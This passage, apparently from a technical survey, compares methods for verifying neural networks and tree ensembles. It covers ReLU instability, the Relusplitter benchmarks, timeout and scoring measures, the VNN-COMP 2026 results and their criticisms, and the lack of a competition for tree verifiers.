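The number of unstable neurons is probably a better guide to difficulty than network size. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) argues that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. The count can also fall during the search, because a neuron that is unstable over the whole region may be stable within a subproblem. A good split can therefore make many neurons stable besides the one it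 splits on. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that detects these newly stable neurons as it searches.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which deals with properties that compare two runs of a network, reports that each split improved the bounds only slightly on its CIFAR-10 model. That model had similar depth and layers to the paper's digit and traffic-sign models but many more unstable neurons.

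Input dimension affects how many neurons are unstable. When every feature can change by up to epsilon, the input to a first-layer neuron can change by up to epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. With an epsilon of 0.01 and weights that average 0.05 in absolute value, the maximum change is 0.0025 for 5 features and 0.39 for 784. Networks with many inputs usually have smaller weights, which offsets part of the difference.

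Depth loosens the bounds further because errors carry over from layer to layer. Suppose the output of the example network feeds a third neuron. That neuron's input never falls below 0.25, so it is always active. But before any splitting, the verifier's lower bound on that input is −0.25, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable and draw another triangle, which loosens the bounds in the next layer. In a deep network, a verifier counts some neurons as unstable only because its bounds are loose.

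Training can reduce all of these problems. The 2018 work on ReLU stability adds a term to the training objective that rewards stable neurons. In the 2017 work on mixed-integer programming, setting more weights to zero also made networks easier to verify. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the objective, so the network learns weights for which simple bounds are tight.

### Relusplitter: the same function, made harder to verify

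Relusplitter directly tests the effect of unstable neurons. Li and Nguyen (2025) built it in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* to turn easy instances into hard ones without changing the correct answer. It replaces a stable neuron with three neurons that compute the same value.

In their example, a neuron receives z = x1 + x2 + 1, which ranges from 3 to 7, so it is always active. Relusplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and uses the identity

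z = ReLU(z − 4.5) − ReLU(4.5 − z) + 4.5.

The first new ReLU receives values from −1.5 to 2.5 and the second from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. A third neuron adds up the results. The function is unchanged, but the network now has four unstable neurons instead of two, which raises the number of possible combinations of states from 4 to 16.

The bounds also get looser. At z = 4.5 the original neuron outputs exactly 4.5, but if the verifier relaxes the two new neurons separately, their triangles allow any result from about 3.6 to 5.4.

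A slowdown could also come from the extra neurons, so Li and Nguyen built a control version of each network with the same added structure but no added instability. They started from instances that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes and tripled the time limit for the modified versions. The table gives the average added time as a multiple of the original verification time. The verifier NeuralSAT adapts techniques from logic solvers.

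| Networks | Instances | α,β-CROWN, control | α,β-CROWN, Relusplitter | NeuralSAT, control | NeuralSAT, Relusplitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 156 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Digits, fully connected | 41 | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.11 | 5.39 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 86 | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.11 | 8.83 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 67 | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.07 | 3.94 |

A few extreme cases dominate these averages. For α,β-CROWN on the digit networks, the median added time was 0.10 times the original time, while the maximum was 149 times. Many of the original instances were so easy that start-up took most of the running time. Time limits hide some of the effect on harder instances. When Li and Nguyen gave 55 timed-out CIFAR-10 instances 20 minutes each, the verifiers solved only 7 of them.

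Stronger verifiers can handle much of this added difficulty. In 2026, two verifiers solved all 120 instances of a benchmark of Relusplitter networks and their originals, while SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 properties that hold.

The original and modified networks have identical accuracy and robustness, so two models can match on the task and still differ greatly in verification time. The same trick works on tree ensembles. Adding a tree along with its negative leaves every score unchanged, but a verifier that bounds each tree separately computes a wider range. An experiment that matches models on accuracy should therefore use models from ordinary training and report how they were trained.

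### Networks trained to be verifiable

Relusplitter's networks are artificial. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that provide more realistic evidence. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained them with MTL-IBP, a form of certified training that combines two objectives, resisting actual attacks and keeping interval bounds tight. Each data set has a convolutional network called CNN-7 and a wider version of it. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and larger photographs than CIFAR-10. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per model, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

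| Network | Data set and epsilon | Undecided images | Timeout rate | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 | 6.58% | 66.04% | 83.54% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,433 | 14.33% | 60.28% | 85.37% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 | 1.34% | 35.49% | 57.19% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 132 | 1.32% | 34.60% | 57.74% |
| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 | 2.36% | 27.81% | 41.21% |
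| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 401 | 4.01% | 28.35% | 41.89% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 images remained undecided. The rates understate the difficulty for the less accurate models, because a misclassified image is itself a counterexample and needs no search. The undecided images make up 2.3% to 16.8% of the correctly classified ones.

Widening the network more than doubled the timeout rate on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2/255 and raised it by 70% on TinyImageNet, but made practically no difference on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The standard-width CIFAR-10 network timed out almost five times as often at 2/255 as at 8/255, a larger difference than width made in any of the three pairs. Width alone is therefore not enough to predict how hard a network is to verify, even within one architecture and one training method.

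The larger epsilon produced fewer timeouts even though it gives the verifier a larger region to cover. Kaulen trained each network for its own epsilon, and training for 8/255 probably has to keep the bounds much tighter, which makes verification easier but lowers accuracy from 84% of images correct to 57%.

Timeouts also make the certified accuracies hard to interpret, because some of the undecided images may be robust. At 2/255 the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the standard one's, but the wide network could still be more robust. The true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one.

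The 2026 competition used 60 of these instances, selected to include many slow or undecided ones, with an average time limit of six minutes per instance. The best tool solved 38, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, so every proof on this benchmark needed more than plain bound propagation.

### Compared with the search for trees

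Verifiers for tree ensembles and neural networks can both stop early and still give a valid bound, and both can work on several subproblems in parallel. Their bounds are loose because they combine values from different trees, or different neurons, that no single input produces together. A tree with only one reachable leaf in the region is the counterpart of a stable neuron. The two kinds of verifier differ more in their individual steps than in these respects.

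| Step | Tree ensemble | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Bound one component | Take the lowest reachable leaf | Draw lines above and below each unstable ReLU |
| Combine the bounds | Add them up across trees | Carry them back through every layer |
| Split | On a tree's leaves or a threshold | On a neuron's state or a feature's range |
| Region after a split | Always a box | A box only after a split on a feature |
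| Nothing left to split | Add up the leaf values | Minimise a linear function over the remaining region |

Only network verifiers need to choose slopes, adjust β and track errors through layers. Tree verifiers have to check that the chosen leaves overlap. The corresponding check for a network is whether any input produces a given combination of neuron states, which can require solving a linear program.

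Network verifiers make up for some of this extra work by using GPUs, which bound many subproblems at once, and by reusing results. The tree experiments described earlier ran on CPUs. BICCOS reuses finished proofs in other parts of the search, while the tree verifiers VoTE, Silva and Veritas do not.

Running times are also hard to compare because the hardware differs. König points out that a GPU verifier uses the whole device for one instance, while CPU verifiers can run one instance on each core, and that GPUs usually cost more to run. If a network takes 10 seconds on a GPU and an ensemble takes 10 seconds on one core of a 32-core machine, the CPU machine could finish up to 32 ensemble instances while the GPU finishes one network instance.

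## Timeout rates and other ways to score a verifier

Running a verifier on a set of instances gives an answer and a running time for each one. Researchers summarize these results in a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can change which tool ranks first.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instances solved | Number of "holds" and "violated" answers within the time limit | How long they took and how many were easy |
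| Timeout rate | Share of instances undecided when time runs out | How close those instances were to a decision |
| Total or mean time | Sum or average of the running times, usually with a timeout counted as the full limit | How long the undecided instances really need |
| Median time | Time within which the tool solves half the instances | The harder half |
| Penalised average time (PAR-k) | Mean time, with a timeout counted as k times the limit | How many instances timed out |
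| Cactus plot | Curve of the number of instances solved against the time allowed for each | Which instances the tool solved |
| Remaining gap | Distance between the upper and lower bounds when the search stops | Whether the bounds settle the property |
| Peak memory | Most memory in use at any moment | How long the tool needed it |
| Marginal contribution | Number of instances that no other tool in the comparison solves | How well the tool does on its own |

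### A timeout is only a lower bound

If a researcher stops a verifier after 60 seconds, they know only that its running time on that instance exceeds 60 seconds. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) notes that most earlier work on forecasting solver times treated stopped runs as if they had finished at the limit. The total times given earlier for VoTE and Silva also count stopped runs this way.

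VoTE took 6,795 seconds to check a model of 150 boosted trees. It timed out on 68 digit images after 60 seconds each, which took about 4,080 seconds, or 60% of the total. It decided the other nearly 10,000 images in the remaining 2,715 seconds, an average of about 0.27 seconds each.

The total therefore depends heavily on how one counts the timeouts:

- Counting each timeout as 60 seconds gives 6,795 seconds.
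- Counting each one double gives 2,715 + 68 × 120 = 10,875 seconds.
- Counting each one ten times gives 43,515 seconds.
- Raising the limit to 1,000 seconds could give anything from about 6,800 to 70,700 seconds, since each of the 68 images might finish just after the first minute or not at all.

The median is the same in every case because VoTE solved far more than half the images. It can't be much above half a second, but it doesn't reflect the 68 images that are still undecided.

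Timeouts can also make two tools look closer in speed than they are. On the forest of 75 trees, VoTE was only 1.2 times faster than Silva by total time. Excluding the time spent on images they never solved, VoTE took about 2,820 seconds and Silva about 4,250, a ratio of 1.5.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for censored data, is a better way to handle timeouts. *Too much information* (2022), a study of solvers for logical formulas, uses the field's standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which tracks the estimated share of instances still unsolved over time. Each time the solver finishes an instance, the estimator multiplies this share by the fraction of running instances that remain. Runs stopped before finishing count only until they are stopped.

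Suppose five instances have a limit of 20 seconds and five have a limit of 100 seconds. The verifier solves two from each group within 20 seconds and another from the second group at 50 seconds. The plain timeout rate is 50%. The estimator gives 60% unsolved at 20 seconds, when three of the six remaining runs stop and three continue. One of those three then finishes, so the estimate at 100 seconds is 60% × 2/3 = 40%. This assumes that the limits are unrelated to difficulty, which is doubtful when researchers give harder instances more time.

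When every instance has the same time limit, the estimate is just the share of instances still unsolved at each moment, and no statistical method can recover what would have happened after the limit.

### Penalties and cactus plots

The penalised average is the total time spent on solved instances, plus k times the time limit for each timeout, divided by the number of instances. The value of k sets how much worse a missing answer counts than a slow one, and it can change the ranking. Suppose tool A solves 90 of 100 instances in 1 second each, tool B solves 95 in 30 seconds each, and the limit is 60 seconds. With k = 1, A averages 6.9 seconds and B averages 31.5. With k = 10, A averages 60.9 seconds and B averages 58.5, so B ranks first.

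Even when the ranking stays the same, the size of the lead can change with the penalty. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) scores three methods for inferring models of timed systems on 240 instances, with a 300-second limit. The worst method's average is 3.6 times the best one's at k = 1 and 5.3 times at k = 10. A claim that one tool is "five times faster" may therefore depend on the choice of k.

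*Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) notes that PAR10 scores (k = 10) from different sets of instances are not comparable. It rescales them so that 0 means matching an ideal selector, which picks the fastest algorithm for each instance, and 1 means matching the best single algorithm. This wouldn't put tree and network verifiers on a common scale, because each kind would be scored relative to different algorithms.

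A cactus plot shows the results for every time limit up to the one used in the experiment, without requiring a choice of timeout penalty. Bunel and colleagues draw a version with the share of properties solved on the vertical axis. If two tools' curves cross, the better tool depends on how long the user is willing to wait. Two tools can also have identical curves but solve different instances.

The gap between bounds is useful when the user wants to know how high or low a score can go, but it can mislead for a yes-or-no property. If the property is that the score stays positive, bounds of 5 and 10 on the minimum score prove the property, while bounds of −0.1 and 0.1 leave it undecided despite the much smaller gap.

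### How rankings depend on the measure

In the comparison of eight network verifiers described earlier, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) recorded why each tool failed, and many failures were not timeouts. On the digit networks, the GPU verifier BaDNB left 1,312 of 2,500 instances unsolved, all because of unsupported network structures or other technical errors. The CPU verifier nnenum failed on 746, all because it ran out of memory at the 3 GB limit. With more memory, it solved few additional instances and mostly timed out instead.

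These failures distort the average times, because König and colleagues count every unsolved instance as 3,600 seconds, whatever the cause. They average over the 2,308 digit instances that at least one GPU verifier solved. BaDNB's average is 1,760 seconds, but its average on the instances it solved works out to about 25 seconds.

The same comparison shows how far marginal contribution can depart from the number of instances solved:

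| GPU verifier, digit networks | Solved | Share of marginal contributions | Share of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

β-CROWN solved the most instances, but at least one of the other two tools solved practically all of them as well. Removing it from the set would therefore lose almost nothing. The other two columns are shares of a total, which makes MN-BaB's 0.69 look larger than it is. β-CROWN missed only 61 of the 2,308 instances, so the contributions of MN-BaB and BaDNB add up to 61 instances at most.

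The Shapley value corrects for overlap between tools. It averages a tool's marginal contribution over every order in which the tools could be added. For counts of solved instances, this gives each instance one point and splits it equally among the tools that solve it. If two tools solve the same eight instances and a third solves only a ninth, their marginal contributions to the full set are 0, 0 and 1, while their Shapley values are 4, 4 and 1.

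The ranking of verifiers also changes with epsilon. Among the five CPU verifiers on digit networks, Marabou was far behind most of the others at small epsilons but matched or beat them at large ones. Over nine epsilons from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou solved 9,457 instances, while VeriNet, the best CPU tool, solved 15,800. Marabou still had the largest marginal contribution of the five.

König and colleagues then adjusted for hardware costs. Renting the GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much as renting the CPU machine, so they cut the GPU tools' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. β-CROWN still solved 2,245 digit instances, only two fewer than before. Because it solved most of these quickly, we can infer little from the count about how it would do on hard instances.

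Counting only proofs also changed the results. On the CIFAR-10 networks, where most instances had counterexamples, MN-BaB no longer seemed to add anything to the other two GPU verifiers.

König and colleagues ran every tool with its default settings. In the results of the 2022 VNN-COMP, where developers had tuned their tools to the benchmarks, they found β-CROWN ahead of the other GPU verifiers almost everywhere. They attribute the difference between these results and their own mostly to the choice of networks. The competition had 17 networks for local robustness, and their study had 79.

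### Timeout rates depend on the choice of instances

A timeout rate depends on the instances as much as on the verifier. For the certified-training networks described earlier, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of the full pool of 60,000 images but left 37% of the 60 competition instances undecided. The networks were the same, though the competition's average time limit was shorter.

Ladner and colleagues explain that Kaulen chose the 60 instances by how long α,β-CROWN had taken to solve them. For each of the six networks, he took two instances solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. Timeouts therefore made up 30% of the benchmark by design. A benchmark needs hard instances to separate strong tools, but its timeout rate doesn't estimate how often a user would see a timeout.

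Selecting instances by one tool's running times also affects comparisons with other tools. The 18 instances that had timed out were already known to be hard for α,β-CROWN, so the selection was slightly biased against it. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) used a verifier called BaBSR to generate its properties, and warns that BaBSR's timeout rates on the easy and medium properties are not comparable with those of other methods.

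Other benchmarks leave out easy instances. The benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, excludes any image for which a standard attack finds a counterexample or a quick bound gives a proof. This raises the timeout rate of every tool that could have solved those instances.

Time limits may have little to do with how long a user would wait. The limit for the collision-avoidance networks is 116 seconds because that lets all 186 instances just fit into the six hours the competition allows per benchmark. In most of their experiments, Bunel and colleagues allowed two hours per property, 120 times the limit for each digit image in the VoTE experiments, so a timeout in their experiments is evidence of much greater difficulty than a timeout in VoTE's.

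Timeout rates from a tree paper and a network paper therefore can't be compared directly. VoTE timed out on about 0.7% of images for the 150 boosted trees, tested on grey digits with 784 features, an epsilon of 1/255 and a limit of one minute. α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% for the wide CIFAR-10 network, tested on colour photographs with 3,072 features, an epsilon of 2/255 and a limit almost 17 times as long. Because the tests differ in all these ways, the rates don't show that networks time out 20 times as often as trees.

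Other figures would support the opposite conclusion, but comparing them is no better. Veritas failed to find the exact maximum for 95% of the insurance problems at depth 8, while α,β-CROWN timed out on only 1.3% of images for the networks trained at 8/255. Finding an exact maximum is harder than checking robustness, and Veritas had only 30 seconds per problem.

### One query or thousands

Measured speed also depends on whether researchers time one query or thousands of queries on the same model. VoTE checked about 10,000 digit images against the smallest boosted ensemble in 2 seconds, including the time to start the program. α,β-CROWN takes 5.6 seconds to start, according to Ladner and colleagues, who measure each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and allow for it in the time limits. Restarting it for 10,000 images would take over 15 hours, not counting the verification itself. A user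 would load the network once, so timing each instance separately makes such a tool look much slower on easy instances than it would be in practice.

Verifiers can also reuse information from one query in the next. Cascioli and colleagues did this for tree ensembles after noticing that counterexamples for a given ensemble tend to change the same few features. On two of their data sets, more than 90% of the features each changed in at most 5% of the counterexamples.

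The method uses up to 500 inputs to find these features. It starts with the 5% of features that change most often and adds more until a statistical test indicates, with 90% confidence, that the restricted search misses an existing counterexample for fewer than 25% of the inputs. For each remaining input, it holds the other features fixed and removes every branch that this makes unreachable, so the search runs on much smaller trees.

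A counterexample for the smaller ensemble is also valid for the original, but failing to find one proves nothing, because changing one of the fixed features might still flip the class. Cascioli and colleagues therefore tested two versions:

- The "pruned" version stops after the restricted search. It was 9 times faster than the ordinary search on average and up to 36 times faster, but when a counterexample existed, it failed to find one about 10% of the time on average.
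- The "mixed" version runs the full search whenever the restricted one finds nothing. It was 4 times faster on average and up to 21 times faster, and it finds a counterexample whenever the full search would.

These gains probably depend on how many inputs have counterexamples. For a robust input, the mixed version has to run the full search anyway, so the restricted search only adds time. The method also brought no consistent gains on data sets with fewer than 25 features. If the user wants the distance to the nearest counterexample, the mixed version can overestimate it, because the nearest one may change a feature that the restricted search held fixed.

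Network verifiers can reuse work too. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves the subproblems from one branch-and-bound search and starts the next, related query from them. This is usually much faster, but can be slower when there are too many saved subproblems.

Another way to save time over many queries is to stop early on those that seem unlikely to finish. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a model to predict during a run whether it would time out. Stopping those runs early cut total time by 64% on average, while the number of instances certified stayed about the same. Most of the time saved had presumably gone into runs that would never have produced an answer, as with VoTE's 68 images.

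VNN-COMP still scores each instance separately, so it gives verifiers no credit for saving computation across queries. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions.

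## The VNN-COMP competition and the lack of one for trees

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has been held every year since 2020. Its organisers run every tool on the same instances under the same time limits, which avoids many of the problems with comparing published timings. Tree ensembles appear to have no equivalent, so most comparisons of tree verifiers come from people who built one of the tools being compared.

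### How the competition works

Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related instances. According to the VNN-COMP website, proposers supply the networks, the properties and a way to generate instances from a random seed. The networks are in ONNX, a widely used file format that stores a model as a graph of standard operations, and the properties are in VNN-LIB.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, and each team wrote its own parser, so the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar and can also describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main part of the 2026 competition came in both versions.

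The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the teams go into the regular track, and the others with at least one vote go into the extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had 6 benchmarks with 245 instances.

Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors and a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on the newer GPU machine. Benchmark proposers set the time limit for each instance, and the limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours. The organisers don't seem to enforce this strictly, since the limits for two regular benchmarks total 11.5 and 15 hours.

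A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is "holds" or "violated". A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. There is no bonus for speed. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark to give the best tool 100 and add up the results, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. In 2026 the verifier NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in a sentence-classification benchmark, but 86 wrong answers reduced its score there to zero.

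The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. They check each reported counterexample by running the network on it, and they count a report of "holds" as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Rounding complicates this check, because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Suppose a property requires the output to stay above 0, and its true minimum is 0.0000005. If the organisers accept counterexamples with outputs up to a millionth above 0, a tool that correctly proved this property loses 150 points. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results both with and without such a tolerance. Adding it raised the number of answers counted as wrong from 0 to 19 for the verifier NNV and from 2 to 20 for CORA.

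In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets 10 points. But the organisers can't use that counterexample to penalise other tools, so two tools can earn full points for opposite answers.

The rules have changed in several other ways since 2020:

- In 2021 the organisers standardised the file formats and the hardware, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).
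- In 2022 they standardised the format for counterexamples and automated the evaluation. They later raised the penalty for wrong answers.
- In 2024 they split the competition into two tracks.
- In 2025 they dropped the bonus for speed.
- In 2026 they published the evaluation software, so that teams can test their tools on their own servers.

### The 2026 results

| Tool | Score | "Holds" | "Violated" | Total solved | Wrong answers |
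|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
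| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The table covers the regular track. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Vibecheck combines mostly known techniques, such as bound propagation and branch-and-bound on a GPU.

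SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool described earlier, solved 46%. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the stronger tools' advantage is mostly in proving that properties hold.

The wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples, and some come from simple bugs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The verifier Marabou had already given 403 wrong answers in 2024, so large counts aren't new.

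The share of instances solved depends heavily on one benchmark, the sentence classifiers, which accounts for 1,080 of the 3,373 instances. Its networks are tiny, with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances.

### Criticisms of the competition

Developers can tune their tools to benchmarks they already know. The *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of May 8 for new benchmarks and June 30 for final tool scripts, which left more than seven weeks for tuning. Many benchmarks are older, since 15 of the 24 in the regular track have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names. The α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate competition version of its tool and advises people to use the main version for anything else.

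New random seeds offer some protection, because they stop teams from tuning to the exact instances. They don't help with the collision-avoidance benchmark, which always uses the same networks and properties. Kaulen and colleagues note that teams in 2025 had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public. The organisers list reducing tuning among their goals in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports, so they evidently don't consider the problem solved.

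Tuning probably doesn't explain most of the ranking, though. NeuralSAT's developers say they don't tune it to individual benchmarks, and it came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. König and colleagues' results with default settings, discussed earlier, also support this.

Many of the benchmarks have also become too easy to separate the best tools. α,β-CROWN solved all 2,166 instances in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and 998 of the 1,207 instances (83%) in the other 11. The organisers see SuperSimple as one way to identify benchmarks that are too easy, and they added harder ones in 2026, including the certified-training benchmark. They also want a fixed set of benchmarks for measuring progress from year to year. Without one, a higher share of solved instances could result from better tools or easier instances.

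Another criticism is that the competition focuses too much on images. In 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks, the networks classify, detect or generate images. These benchmarks contain about a third of the instances but nearly all of the 209 that α,β-CROWN left unsolved. The sentence benchmark was meant to correct a similar imbalance in verification research, and others cover power grids, databases and aircraft maintenance. But no benchmark uses the kind of data for which tree ensembles are most common, such as data on credit applications or card fraud. Even the hardest VNN-COMP instances therefore reveal little about how hard it would be to verify a network for such data.

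VNN-COMP's most serious weakness is that nobody checks the proofs. The tool SobolBox samples inputs and reports "holds" if the outputs it finds stay within the allowed range. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the competition counted 204 of them as correct.

An unchecked answer can also change other tools' scores. ACT reported "holds" for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT got 100 points and α,β-CROWN got 61.5. ACT may have been right every time, but the competition has no way to confirm it. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because it leaves out most images with known counterexamples.

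Two other benchmarks are designed to catch false proofs. SAT ReLU turns logical formulas with known answers into networks, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that are hard to find. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on SoundnessBench, where Vibecheck finished first despite solving fewer instances. In the long term, the organisers want every "holds" answer to come with a proof that others can check.

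Some of the organisers also compete. Bak is a general chair of the competition, co-authored Vibecheck and nnenum, and proposed three regular benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the organisers publish the benchmarks, scoring scripts and results, but teams still have some influence over which kinds of problem the competition includes.

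### Tree verifiers have no equivalent

In 2021 Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani wrote that formal verification of machine-learning models had no well-established competition. VNN-COMP has since become one for neural networks, but as of December 2026 tree verifiers seem to have no competition or widely shared benchmark, though a small or very recent one may exist.

The closest existing event also uses only neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which networks control systems such as cars and aircraft, and tools must verify how the whole system behaves over time. Four tools took part in 2026 on 12 benchmarks, and the organisers did not rank them.

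Researchers working on trees instead choose their own data, models and limits. For example, *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) used classifiers with up to 26 classes. The table compares its settings with those of four other studies.

| Study | Data | Trees and depth | Time limit | Processor | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devos and colleagues, 2020 | Insurance, housing, forestry, particle physics | 25–200 trees, depth 3–8 | 30 s per problem | Intel Core i7-2600 | Merging method of Chen and colleagues |
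| Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021 | Digits | 25–150 trees, depth 5–10 | 60 s per image | Intel Xeon Gold 6130 | Silva |
| Cascioli and colleagues, 2024 | Ten data sets, including digits and particle physics | On five of them, 50 trees of depth 6 or 10 | 60 s per input, 6 h per run | Intel E3-1225 | MILP and ordinary Veritas |
| Devos and colleagues, 2024 | Seven data sets, including digits, letters and wine | Boosted: 5–20 trees per class, depth 4–14. Forests: 10–40 trees, depth 5–15 | Models small enough to avoid timeouts | Intel E3-1225 | Comparing classes in pairs |
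| Gerlach and colleagues, 2025 | Six data sets, including credit, card fraud and malware | 5–125 trees, depth 3–9 | 12 h per run | AMD EPYC 7543 | Other training methods, not other verifiers |

Verification problems can differ greatly in difficulty even when studies share a data set. Three of these studies use handwritten digits, but one allows each pixel to change by 1 grey level, another by about 10 and the third by about 76. Their ensembles also differ in size, so their times can't be used together to rank verifiers.

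The 2021 study by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani is the nearest substitute for a competition. They report that only Ranzato and Zanella had previously compared the speed of several tree verifiers, using different models and time limits for different tools. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore reused Silva's models, converting them into VoTE's format.

To check the conversion, they translated each model into VoTE's format and back, and confirmed that the result was identical to the original. In doing so, they noticed that VoTE represented leaf values as 64-bit floating-point numbers, whereas Silva used 32-bit integers and rescaled them during the analysis. They added the same rescaling to VoTE so that both tools would analyze the same model.

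They also measured time and memory with one external program, because the tools' own timers worked differently. When both tools solved the same number of images, the tools reported the same number as robust.

This check can miss some errors. If a converter changes every "less than" to "less than or equal to" and then changes it back, the final file matches the original, but the two tools have analyzed slightly different models. Running both models on inputs exactly at the thresholds would reveal the difference.

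It also doesn't replace a neutral organiser. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found their tool, VoTE, faster than Silva on most models, contrary to earlier measurements by Silva's developers. The newer comparison was more careful, but each group found its own tool faster.

### An error that a competition might have caught

Devos and colleagues found a flaw in how ensembles with more than two classes are usually verified against targeted attacks, in which an attacker wants the model to predict a particular class. The usual method compares the target class with each other class separately, searching each time for an input on which the target class scores higher. But it may find a different input for each comparison, and there may be no single input on which the target class outscores all the others.

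In their example, a forest sorts people into classes 0, 1 and 2 by age, height and body mass index (BMI). For a 32-year-old with a BMI of 20, the scores depend on height as follows:

| Height | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 15 | 6 | 18 | Class 2 |
| 201 | 16 | 20 | 8 | Class 1 |

Class 0 scores higher than class 1 in the first row and higher than class 2 in the second. In this forest, class 0 can outscore class 1 only when the height is below 200, and can outscore class 2 only when the height is at least 200, so the model never predicts class 0. A verifier that solves the two comparisons separately could wrongly report that the attack is possible.

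Devos and colleagues tested about 136,000 targeted attacks. On the six real data sets, the usual method failed to settle 7% to 30% of cases for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for random forests. In these cases it found an input for every comparison, but none of them was a successful attack.

They call these results incorrect, although in many cases an attack existed and the method had not found it. If we take an input for every comparison to mean that an attack is possible, that conclusion is false in at most 16% of cases for boosted trees and 21% for forests, with both maximums on the letter-recognition data.

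The flaw doesn't affect ordinary local robustness, including the results for digit classifiers described earlier. If any other class beats the original one somewhere in the region, the prediction changes there, whichever class scores highest.

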